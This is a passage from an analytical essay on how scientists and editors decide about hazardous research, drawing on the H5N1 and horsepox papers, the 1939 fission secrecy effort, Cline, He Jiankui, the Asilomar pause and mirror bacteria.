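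Making every refusal binding on all the other bodies would give each of them a veto, and five panels would then miss about 15% of good steps. It is better to assign each proposal to one body in advance, by a rule the applicant can't influence, and to keep a record of refusals that other bodies must check. If several countries or institutions each have a legitimate claim to decide, they can appoint a joint panel or vote. An applicant with new evidence should go back to the body that refused, unless there is good reason to think it was biased.

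## Deciding whether to publish hazardous research

Some research on diseases could both help people defend against them and help someone cause an outbreak. Biologists call this dual-use research of concern. A researcher who has such a result, or an editor who receives it, has to decide whether to publish it when other laboratories may be close to the same result and other journals may be willing to print it.

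When several researchers know how to make a dangerous pathogen, any one of them may be able to publish the method, whatever the rest want. Publication also increases the number of people who could take a second and much worse step, making the pathogen, because anyone with enough skill can then try to follow the method. Nobody can withdraw the method once others have read it, and the danger may grow for years as skills and equipment become more common.

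### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 two teams altered it until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

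The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. According to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), the board's 25 members agreed that the journals should print the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government sent the journals this recommendation in December as a non-binding request.

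At that point each team could have posted its full paper online, and each journal could have printed the one it held, but none of them did. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but "grudgingly agreed" to revise, an example of deferring in action without changing one's mind. That all four held back was weak evidence about the merits of publication, because they were all responding to a single judgment by the board.

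Some of the information was already public. Alberts noted in *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* that Fouchier had explained his work at a conference in September and then to journalists. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which lasted about a year. The pause slowed new hazardous results but did not settle what to do with the two papers.

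The board met again in March, after both authors had revised their manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The two sides disagreed about these points:

- **How dangerous the details were.** The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses seemed about as pathogenic as the original, and that his paper could enable misuse in the near term.
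- **How soon defenders could use them.** The majority expected the data to help with monitoring outbreaks and choosing vaccines. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

The majority also feared that withholding the data would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The World Health Organization had advised full publication a month earlier, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. HealthDay (2012) reported the US government's approval in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

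So the authors and editors had the power to publish, but they waited for a committee. The reliability of its verdict on Fouchier's paper depends on how independently its members judged. If the voters made independent errors, like the actors in the model, a 12 to 6 vote would favour publication by odds of about 22,000 to 1. If half the variance of their errors was shared, the odds would be only about 3 to 1. The members had read the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations, so the lower figure is probably nearer the truth. Odds of 3 to 1 are good enough for an ordinary decision, but not for one where a mistake might help somebody start a pandemic.

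### The horsepox paper

No comparable board reviewed the next major case. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a virus that has apparently died out in nature, from pieces of manufactured DNA. Horsepox is no threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The journal *PLOS ONE* published their work in January 2018.

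Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1% chance of making that mistake, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them would make it.

Noyce and Evans (2018) gave their reasons in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine and that the techniques would help in designing viruses to treat cancer. They argued that capable scientists could already learn what they needed from earlier papers, and that the work still required advanced training and insider knowledge. They had informed the WHO of their research interests, obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate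 the paper.

Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the claims for the vaccine had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker business case. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who tried to stop publication. He thought it reasonable to ask why the journal couldn't hold back some details until there had been a wider discussion.

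NPR also found that the synthesis might never have happened if the partners had talked more. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans had known this since 2014 but didn't pursue the sample because old restrictions on it might have made a vaccine harder to sell. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, the company that paid for the work, said he learned of the sample only in 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known. Evans said he thought they had discussed it.

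This commercial interest makes the laboratory's decision a poor example of the curse, which concerns people who all want the common good. The journals' decisions are a better example, because the journals had no obvious stake in the vaccine.

Other journals had declined the paper. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, a reprint of a July 2017 report by the health news site STAT, says that two had turned it down so far. A month later, Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* described them as leading journals and predicted that the paper would most likely be published anyway. The journals' reasons are less clear. NPR says that "a couple" of journals didn't want the manuscript and that at least one mentioned biosecurity, but doesn't name either journal.

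The reasons for earlier refusals matter to the next editor. If two others independently refused the paper because they thought it was too dangerous, she is in the same position as the scientist described earlier, whose confidence that publication would do good fell from 75% to 25% once he took his two colleagues' silence into account. She learns nothing about the danger if they refused the paper because it was dull.

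If an author keeps submitting a paper after each rejection, the most willing journal decides whether it is published. In the standard example of a harmful step, one journal would have a 16% chance of accepting the paper, but an author who could try ten independent journals would have an 82% chance of acceptance. Research can also become public without a journal. Lederman pointed out that a patent application would have made the work public anyway.

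*PLOS ONE* had a committee for papers like this one. NPR reports that the chair, Grant McFadden, and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. McFadden was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well and considered the advance fairly minor. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy disagreed, saying the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. The committee had the expertise to judge the science, but its members were likely to share the authors' blind spots about misuse.

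### What journals have stopped

Fifteen years earlier, a group of editors and scientists had publicly accepted responsibility for such decisions. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) says that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and that the paper should then "be modified, or not be published". The editors of *Nature* and *PNAS* signed it, as did Ronald Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, who later sat on the *PLOS ONE* committee that approved the horsepox paper.

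It is hard to find a well-known paper that this kind of screening kept out of print. In 2005 the NSABB considered advising against publishing details of the recreated 1918 pandemic flu virus, but decided not to. The H5N1 papers appeared after a delay of several months. The horsepox paper appeared despite at least one journal's security concerns. But these cases are a biased sample, because the public rarely hears about papers that an editor rejects and the author then abandons. Screening may also have led authors to remove details before anyone complained.

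The more basic problem is that the statement has no rule for disagreements between editors, only a request that each be careful. One journal's refusal doesn't bind the others, so a paper can still be published if any one journal accepts it. Arturo Casadevall, the editor of the journal *mBio*, told NPR that editors can't evaluate how others might misuse information, and he wanted a national security board they could turn to.

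A shared panel would help even if its members were no wiser than the editors. If three journals judge a harmful paper separately, there is a 40% chance that at least one accepts it. If all three send it to the same panel of five and follow the majority, the chance falls to 3%. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If half the error variance is shared, the chances are about 32% and 11%. The panel would also need authority over patents and online posting, or an author could bypass it.

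### Between publishing and silence

Authors and editors have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The options differ in how much authors and editors can still change later and in how many more people become able to act.

| Option | What the holder can still change | Who could release or misuse the details |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | Anyone with the necessary skill |
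| Redaction (publishing without key details) | The holder can add the details later, but can't hide that the result is possible | People who have seen the full paper, and experts who can fill the gap |
| Restricted sharing | The holder can add recipients, but can't make any of them forget | Every recipient |
| Notifying authorities first | Almost everything | The present holders and the officials they tell |
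| Delay | Everything, until the delay ends | The present holders |

Other laboratories may make the same discovery under any of these options.

Redaction works best when the missing details are hard to work out. Evans told STAT that he didn't want to include detailed instructions, and that anybody knowledgeable in the field would know enough to repeat the work. If he was right, leaving out the details would stop only people without much expertise. That can still be worth doing, since there are many more of them than experts. Coyne (2018) writes in *Horsepox* that the article nevertheless contained "highly detailed methods".

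**Restricted sharing** gives the details only to defenders, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted the US government to guarantee access for all responsible scientists who asked. If fifty people receive the details and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. The NSABB was still calling for a workable system in March 2012, so the choice was still close to one between publishing the details and withholding them from everyone.

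Telling the authorities first is most useful if they can prepare before the result comes out. After the horsepox paper appeared, the US government and the companies that make DNA began considering how to strengthen their checks on customers' orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Doing this before publication would have been better. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) warned that the existing checks didn't cover most of these companies.

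Delaying publication only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to prepare. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, accepted that the H5N1 details would get out eventually, but he hoped that withholding them would give work on vaccines and drugs a head start.

These options can be combined. An author can tell the authorities, wait while they prepare, and then publish a redacted paper while sharing the details with a small group. Each stage leaves the next one open, whereas full publication closes them all. (Companies that release AI models in stages have a similar choice.)

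### The case for openness

Secrecy also does harm, and the people harmed may never find out. A laboratory that could have used a result to develop a treatment may not know that the result exists. The NSABB's majority thought that knowledge of specific mutations could help officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds or people. A virologist quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* said that publication lets others extend a finding, and that little-known scientists often do the best experiments. Restricted sharing would probably exclude such scientists.

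Openness also helps scientists find mistakes, including mistakes about how dangerous a result is. In December 2011 the reports described the altered H5N1 strains as both lethal and easily transmissible in ferrets. By March, most of the NSABB doubted that any strain was both. This is good evidence for outside checking, but weaker evidence that everyone needed the full details, because the board did its checking by questioning the authors in private.

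Another common argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon make the same discovery. After news of the horsepox synthesis, CIDRAP News' *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* quoted several researchers who had long expected it, including Michael Osterholm, who thought it unlikely to be an isolated event. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication. This difficulty reduces the danger of publishing, but it also makes early rediscovery less likely. Anyone who defends a paper by arguing both that the method is too hard for attackers and that others will soon find it has to explain who those others are.

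A hazardous result may not stay secret for long, because other researchers can rediscover it. If each of three other laboratories has a 10% chance per year of finding and publishing the result, the chance that it stays secret for two years is only about 53%. But likely rediscovery reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing now, since defenders would also have got the result from someone else. Two years may also be long enough for defenders to prepare. The chance of rediscovery is therefore a strong reason to warn defenders quickly, but a much weaker reason to tell everybody.

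Researchers who publish because "someone else will publish it" are also assuming that others will decide to publish. If the others are holding back because they think publication would do harm, their restraint is a reason to hold back too. Each laboratory that publishes because it expects others to do so makes that prediction come true.

Noyce and Evans argued more broadly that attempts to oppose technological advances have always failed in the end, so governments should control the products instead. Canada, for example, makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus. But laws against possession deter people who obey the law or fear getting caught, which may not include a terrorist. Noyce and Evans also reported that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years, so a method that few people could use in 2018 may later be within reach of many more. *The evolution of the United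 States nucleic acid screening policies* already describes the horsepox protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out.

The case for openness is strongest when many defenders can act quickly and need the exact details. It is weaker when a warning would help them nearly as much. The horsepox paper seems closer to this second situation, because the news that someone had recreated a poxvirus was enough to show that smallpox might return. The H5N1 papers are less clear-cut, because monitoring a virus may require knowing which mutations to look for.

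### The rules since 2025

By the time an editor sees a paper, the hazardous result already exists and several people know it. Recent American rules therefore concentrate on whether the research should happen. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also gave them 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy that was about to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any new policy.

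The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and that does, or has a substantial risk of doing, any of seven things, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Projects that only might do one of these things need a review by an independent national body, which the government is due to set up in October 2026. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

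The new policy closes some of the gaps that the horsepox work exposed. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that the earlier rules didn't cover that work because it was privately funded, took place in Canada, and used a virus that wasn't on the list of covered agents. The 2026 policy replaces the list with a judgment of risk, so the ban could now cover recreating an extinct virus that nobody had listed. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report hazardous research funded by others. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, which it leaves to further regulation or legislation.

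The policy bars American funding of dangerous work abroad and encourages other countries to stop such work, but a foreign laboratory that takes no American money can continue if its own country's rules allow it.

For federally funded research, the policy comes close to requiring several approvals in a row. A potentially dangerous project has to be approved by the institution, the national review body and the funding agency. If each approved 84% of good projects and 16% of harmful ones, and their errors were independent, all three would approve about 60% of the good projects and only 0.4% of the harmful ones. Losing 40% of good projects is a serious loss, but it may be justified if the worst outcome is a pandemic.

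An author refused by one journal can still publish if another accepts the paper. The policy says journals "should consider" setting up review procedures and "could consider" stricter review of hazardous manuscripts, but it doesn't require either. It also exempts purely computational research unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

### Applying the steps to a result in hand

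The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, which has a hazardous result that five to ten groups could publish, should first check whether it is still free to make the decision itself. If it has US federal funding and its work may meet the definition of dangerous research, it must stop the work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

If the rules leave the choice open, the laboratory can estimate the chance that somebody will publish, which was between 41% and 54% in the earlier calculation. A high figure is a reason to warn defenders soon, since the secret may not last, but it doesn't justify publishing first.

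The laboratory should then find out whether the other groups have seen the result and kept quiet, or haven't found it yet. It can ask one or two discreet people for their judgment, preferably including a security expert from outside the field. If these advisers disagree about full publication, the laboratory can start with the option that releases the least while still giving defenders what they need, and set a date to reconsider the rest. Every co-author needs to agree to this plan, because any of them could post the paper alone.

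An editor who receives a paper on hazardous research should ask whether other journals have refused it, and why. She can then consider whether she would still publish it if they had all refused it as too dangerous. If she would not, she should send it to reviewers who understand both the science and how it could be misused, and who don't know the authors well, before deciding. If the author says that earlier journals only found the paper uninteresting, she can ask to see the rejection letters.

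## When one scientist breaks a collective restraint

A collective restraint is an agreement or shared norm under which everyone able to take a particular step holds off for now. Each of them can still act, so the member least convinced by the restraint can end it for everybody.

Knowing why a scientist broke the restraint helps others choose a response. Better evidence might correct an honest misjudgment, but someone who fears losing a race needs an assurance about credit, and someone who is after money or fame may respond only to a penalty. People who want different outcomes are a separate case. The most useful evidence of motive is usually what the scientist told those who could have stopped the work, because someone who honestly disagrees has little reason to mislead them. What the scientist stood to gain is weaker evidence, because nearly every scientist gains from being first.

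### Joliot-Curie and the neutrons

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons, they could sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared this would lead to a bomb and wanted physicists to keep their results from Nazi Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs Szilard's attempt from letters and interviews.

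On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium did release neutrons. But he described the letter as background to a cable that he might send later. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Paris that he was working on fission too, and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

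Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Laboratories would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

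Joliot-Curie's team replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, and asked again. Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons.

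His colleagues later recalled several reasons. He believed in open, international science. He thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that industrial nuclear power was much closer. If the team lost the race to publish, it might also lose the money to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group.

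Rivalry clearly played a part, but Weisskopf's plan already protected the team's claim to be first. Even a man who cared only about credit could have accepted it if he had trusted the others to do the same. Suppose there were four other groups and he thought each was 80% likely to keep quiet. The chance that all four would do so was 41%. At 95% each, it would have been 81%. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Calling Joliot-Curie's decision a breach is also a little unfair, since he had never agreed to anything.

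His refusal ended the attempt. The Columbia groups printed their papers, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, also says that self-censorship largely collapsed at this point. Weart credits the April paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. The paper's estimate was too high, since the true figure is about 2.5, but it alarmed governments because it was the most optimistic measurement. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. Every nuclear physicist already knew about fission, though, so publication probably brought these programmes forward rather than causing them. It also helped alert Germany's enemies, so its overall effect on the war is hard to judge.

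### Cline and the two patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting healthy genes into patients' cells. He and his colleagues applied to the university's research ethics committee in May 1979. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for an American bioethics commission, Cline could reject any reviewers who were direct competitors. Four outside experts reviewed the proposal, and all of them thought it premature.

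In July 1980, before the committee had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The committee turned him down the day after he finished.

In the earlier example of five people voting, a step that four of them voted against had less than a 1% chance of being good. The four experts had probably read much of the same research, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the four votes in the example, but Cline had no new evidence to counter it. He had never tested this version of the procedure in animals, and he treated the girl before his Italian collaborator's laboratory results were known.

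Cline maintained that he had acted for the patients' sake. JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering* reports that a senior Israeli health official defended the operation as an attempt to cure a dangerous illness, although the Health Ministry had known nothing about it until newspapers reported it. But Cline had assured the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources, and then he used it. He may have believed in the treatment, but that doesn't explain why he deceived his patients. He also denied everything when a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, telephoned to ask about the rumours.

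Neither patient benefited, according to ASGCT's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy*. In October 1980, The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* reported that the university had asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division. He later resigned as department chairman and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigation's report to relevant research proposals. Cook-Deegan considers the punishment fitting because Cline may have been trying to enhance his reputation, and that is mainly what he lost.

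### He Jiankui and the people he told

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting and altering genes, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Any children they have could inherit the changes.

The existing guidance did not forbid this outright. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that such trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". According to Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019), the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He after the news broke whether he had understood these principles, and he said he had complied with all the criteria.

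That is hard to accept. The fathers had HIV, but a standard laboratory procedure already kept them from passing it to the embryos, so the editing met no pressing medical need. It also failed to alter both copies of the gene in one twin, leaving that twin unprotected. He Jiankui himself had told a meeting in California in January 2017 that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", but five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do it.

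The historian Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the National Academies helped cause this by failing to set a clear enough limit. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He, and his secrecy suggests that she is right. A clear ban might still have influenced the people he told, because they would have known he was breaking it.

There were many of them. Ryan Ferrell, who handled He's publicity, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected. Their reactions varied:

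- Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford University, discouraged him, then urged him to get proper approval. When he heard about the pregnancy, he called it "quite an achievement".
- The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned He that he was risking the child's health, and asked not to be kept informed. CGTN's *U.S. Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies* says that he stayed on as an adviser to He's company for eight more months.
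- Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, spent more than half an hour explaining why the plan was wrong. He assumed that he had talked He out of it, but the trial was already under way.
- Steve Lombardi, a consultant, told He to deal with the ethics but also looked for investors in a company that would offer "genetic medical tourism".

CNN's *Chinese scientist was told not to create world's first gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that everyone He Jiankui consulted told him not to create the babies. *Science*'s account is more detailed and less flattering to his confidants. It shows how someone can consult widely without being restrained. He talked to people privately, often after he had started, and gave none of them the power to stop him.

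His motives were probably mixed. He talked about sparing families the stigma of HIV, but he also discussed opening a clinic. Official Chinese investigators accused him of seeking "personal fame and gain" but published no evidence.

He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The consequences for other people were less clear. Stanford cleared three of its researchers without releasing details. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate and attended a meeting with prospective parents. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* notes a report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies through his lawyers. A year after the announcement, MIT Technology Review (2019) found that the scientific facts were still hidden because journals were unsure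 whether it was ethical to publish He's manuscripts.

### The pause that held

The best-known restraint that worked was the 1974 pause in certain kinds of recombinant-DNA research. It began in 1971, when the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. Pollack worried that the bacteria might spread harmful genes, so he phoned Berg to dissuade him. Berg dropped the experiment and later chaired the committee that called for the pause.

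On the last day of the Asilomar conference, an NIH committee adopted the participants' draft statement as interim rules. According to Cook-Deegan, nobody is known to have broken the voluntary pause.

His two reasons are that scientists really were worried about the hazard and that they soon understood a breach could destroy public trust and threaten the whole field. The guidelines that followed held nearly as well. Apart from Cline's, the only known violation was in 1977, when two researchers in San Francisco used a type of carrier DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. The first had heard about the approval by telephone and apparently did not know that he also needed the director's certification. He later destroyed the bacteria.

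The table compares this pause with the three restraints that failed.

| Restraint | Able actors | Clarity of the rule | Visibility of a breach | End date | Penalty known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium results, 1939 | Two teams at first | Still under negotiation | High, since the breach was a publication | None | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | High: it named the experiments to avoid | Fairly high, because credit required publishing | A planned conference | Public distrust and stricter laws |
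| Gene therapy, 1980 | Probably few | High: get approval first | Low abroad | The committee's decision | Loss of funding |
| Edited babies, 2018 | Several teams, many clinics | Low | Low until birth | None | Unclear |

The successful pause, in 1974, had a clear rule and a definite event at which scientists could expect permission to resume. Many of the biologists also thought the work they were pausing might infect them. Four cases are too few to separate these factors. The number of groups able to act doesn't explain the pattern, because the 1939 attempt failed with two teams and the 1974 pause held with many laboratories. Severe punishment doesn't explain it either, since the 1974 pause had no formal penalty.

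A short restraint is much easier to keep than a long one. Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance per year of breaking the restraint. The chance of no breach would be about 56% over the seven months between the committee's appeal and Asilomar, but about 1 in 23,000 over ten years. The lack of breaches in 1974–75 is therefore poor evidence that the same pause would have lasted for a decade. Cook-Deegan also argues that scientists will slow down for a while but resist a permanent limit, especially once they start to doubt the danger.

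### What a colleague can do

Pollack's call shows that a private objection can be enough when the other person hasn't started and is open to argument. Porteus's conversation with He Jiankui shows the danger of doing nothing more. Porteus had been told that an ethics committee had approved the trial, but the hospital named on the approval form later said that its committee had never met to discuss it and that the signatures were probably forged. If that is true, one enquiry to the hospital in January 2018 might have exposed the plan three months before He Jiankui told colleagues about a pregnancy.

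A colleague who hears of a planned breach should ask whether the work has begun and who approved it, then check the answer with whoever supposedly gave approval. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the colleague should object in writing, refuse any further help and tell somebody with the power to stop the work, such as the scientist's employer, funder or regulator.

Kofler (2019) reports in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that He's confidants defended their silence partly by saying they had been uncertain about his intentions. Charo told reporters that it wasn't clear how anyone would have raised concerns. Both excuses have some merit, but a report to a regulator doesn't require certainty, because the regulator can investigate. If a false alarm does one-twentieth as much harm as a timely report would prevent, any plan with more than about a 5% chance of being real is worth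 reporting.

A false alarm can harm the scientist under suspicion. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for the recombinant-DNA work of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly scorned the guidelines. His grants for that work were frozen for five months before investigators cleared him. A confidential enquiry is a fairer first step than a public accusation.

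People may also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak up. If each of the sixty people on Ferrell's list had been 5% likely to alert an authority in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would have been 95%. But their reasons for silence were not independent, because many were He's friends or business contacts, and few knew whom to tell. As with other pivotal choices, it is safer for each person to decide as if nobody else will report the plan.

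Journalists exposed both Cline and He, but only after they had acted. Going to a journalist is a reasonable last resort when the act itself is dangerous, but a bad idea when the danger is in the method, as with the H5N1 and horsepox papers, because publicity could spread the method.

### Whether one breach ends the restraint

The effect of a breach depends largely on what the restraint was protecting. If it was protecting a secret, one publication can make everyone else's silence pointless. Fermi argued this in March 1939, when he said the first French paper had left nothing to hide.

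There were still other secrets to protect. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep this secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a rare form of hydrogen instead.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without realising its importance for a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publications on fission, with no government involvement. Germany was defeating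 France by then, and the war probably did more than the Berkeley paper to change scientists' minds. But the protests helped to settle whether to withhold papers.

When each act does separate harm, the rest of the group still has good reason to hold back after one member acts. Other scientists learned little of use from Cline's experiment, and it led the NIH to create a national system for reviewing gene therapy, which had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996. He Jiankui's experiment led China to tighten its rules and increased calls for a worldwide moratorium, although the organisers of the Hong Kong conference where he spoke declined to ask for a ban.

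So both breaches strengthened the formal rules without making the underlying technique less attractive. For gene therapy, the new rules gave scientists an approved way to go ahead.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several companies now want a similar route for embryo editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a September 2026 visit to Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on donated embryos carrying inherited diseases. Preventive is doing similar work in San Francisco. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

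The technique has improved since 2018. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported changing single letters of DNA in early embryos without detecting any chromosome damage. Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, notes that the team still considers clinical use premature.

Neither company's laboratory research breaks the restraint. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, says she wants to persuade Congress to lift a ban that prevents the US drug regulator from considering trials. Asking openly for a change in the rules is the opposite of what Cline and He did. But some scientists doubt that the companies' real aim is to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that they are really in the business of improving babies.

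The case for urgency is also fairly weak. Most couples at risk can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. According to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely thinks editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people. But delay still harms the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo.

Laboratory data alone can't settle whether edited children would be healthy. Even if the first 30 were all born healthy, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 10%, since a risk that high would produce no cases among 30 births about 4% of the time. Someone will eventually have to decide whether to accept that uncertainty, and it matters who makes that decision.

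About 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, according to diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, but many others don't. Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. A company could show good faith by promising not to start a pregnancy anywhere until an independent regulator had approved it, and by publishing its failures as well as its successes. Governments could make waiting easier by saying what evidence would persuade them to consider a trial. A ban on even looking at applications leaves its opponents no legitimate option except lobbying.

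### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror cell would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not support attempts to make them. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which may make useful drugs.

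This restraint has a great advantage over the others because it began before anybody could break it. The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. In 1935 Szilard tried to get physicists to agree on secrecy at a similarly early stage, and predicted they would think it premature until it was too late. Today's biologists have been more willing to listen, perhaps because none of them has to give up a nearly finished result.

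The rule is also fairly clear, since a cell either reproduces or doesn't. But the restraint has no end date, and ignoring a call from scientists carries no legal penalty. If the necessary tools get cheaper, the number of actors able to make a mirror cell could go from zero to dozens without anyone breaking the rule. Laboratories could make each component for good reasons, leaving only a short final step for somebody else.

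A breach would also be worse than He Jiankui's embryo editing. The harm he risked was limited to a few children and their descendants, so the world could respond with stricter laws. If mirror bacteria spread as the scientists fear, stricter laws afterwards would achieve little. It therefore makes sense to set limits on the last few components, before anyone reaches the final step, and to have one international body review new evidence at fixed intervals. Biologists who come to doubt the danger could then make their case there, as biologists did at Asilomar.

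## Deciding on solar geoengineering

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would release sulphur dioxide or other material into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to form a haze of tiny particles. The haze would reflect a small part of the sunlight into space, so less would warm the ground.

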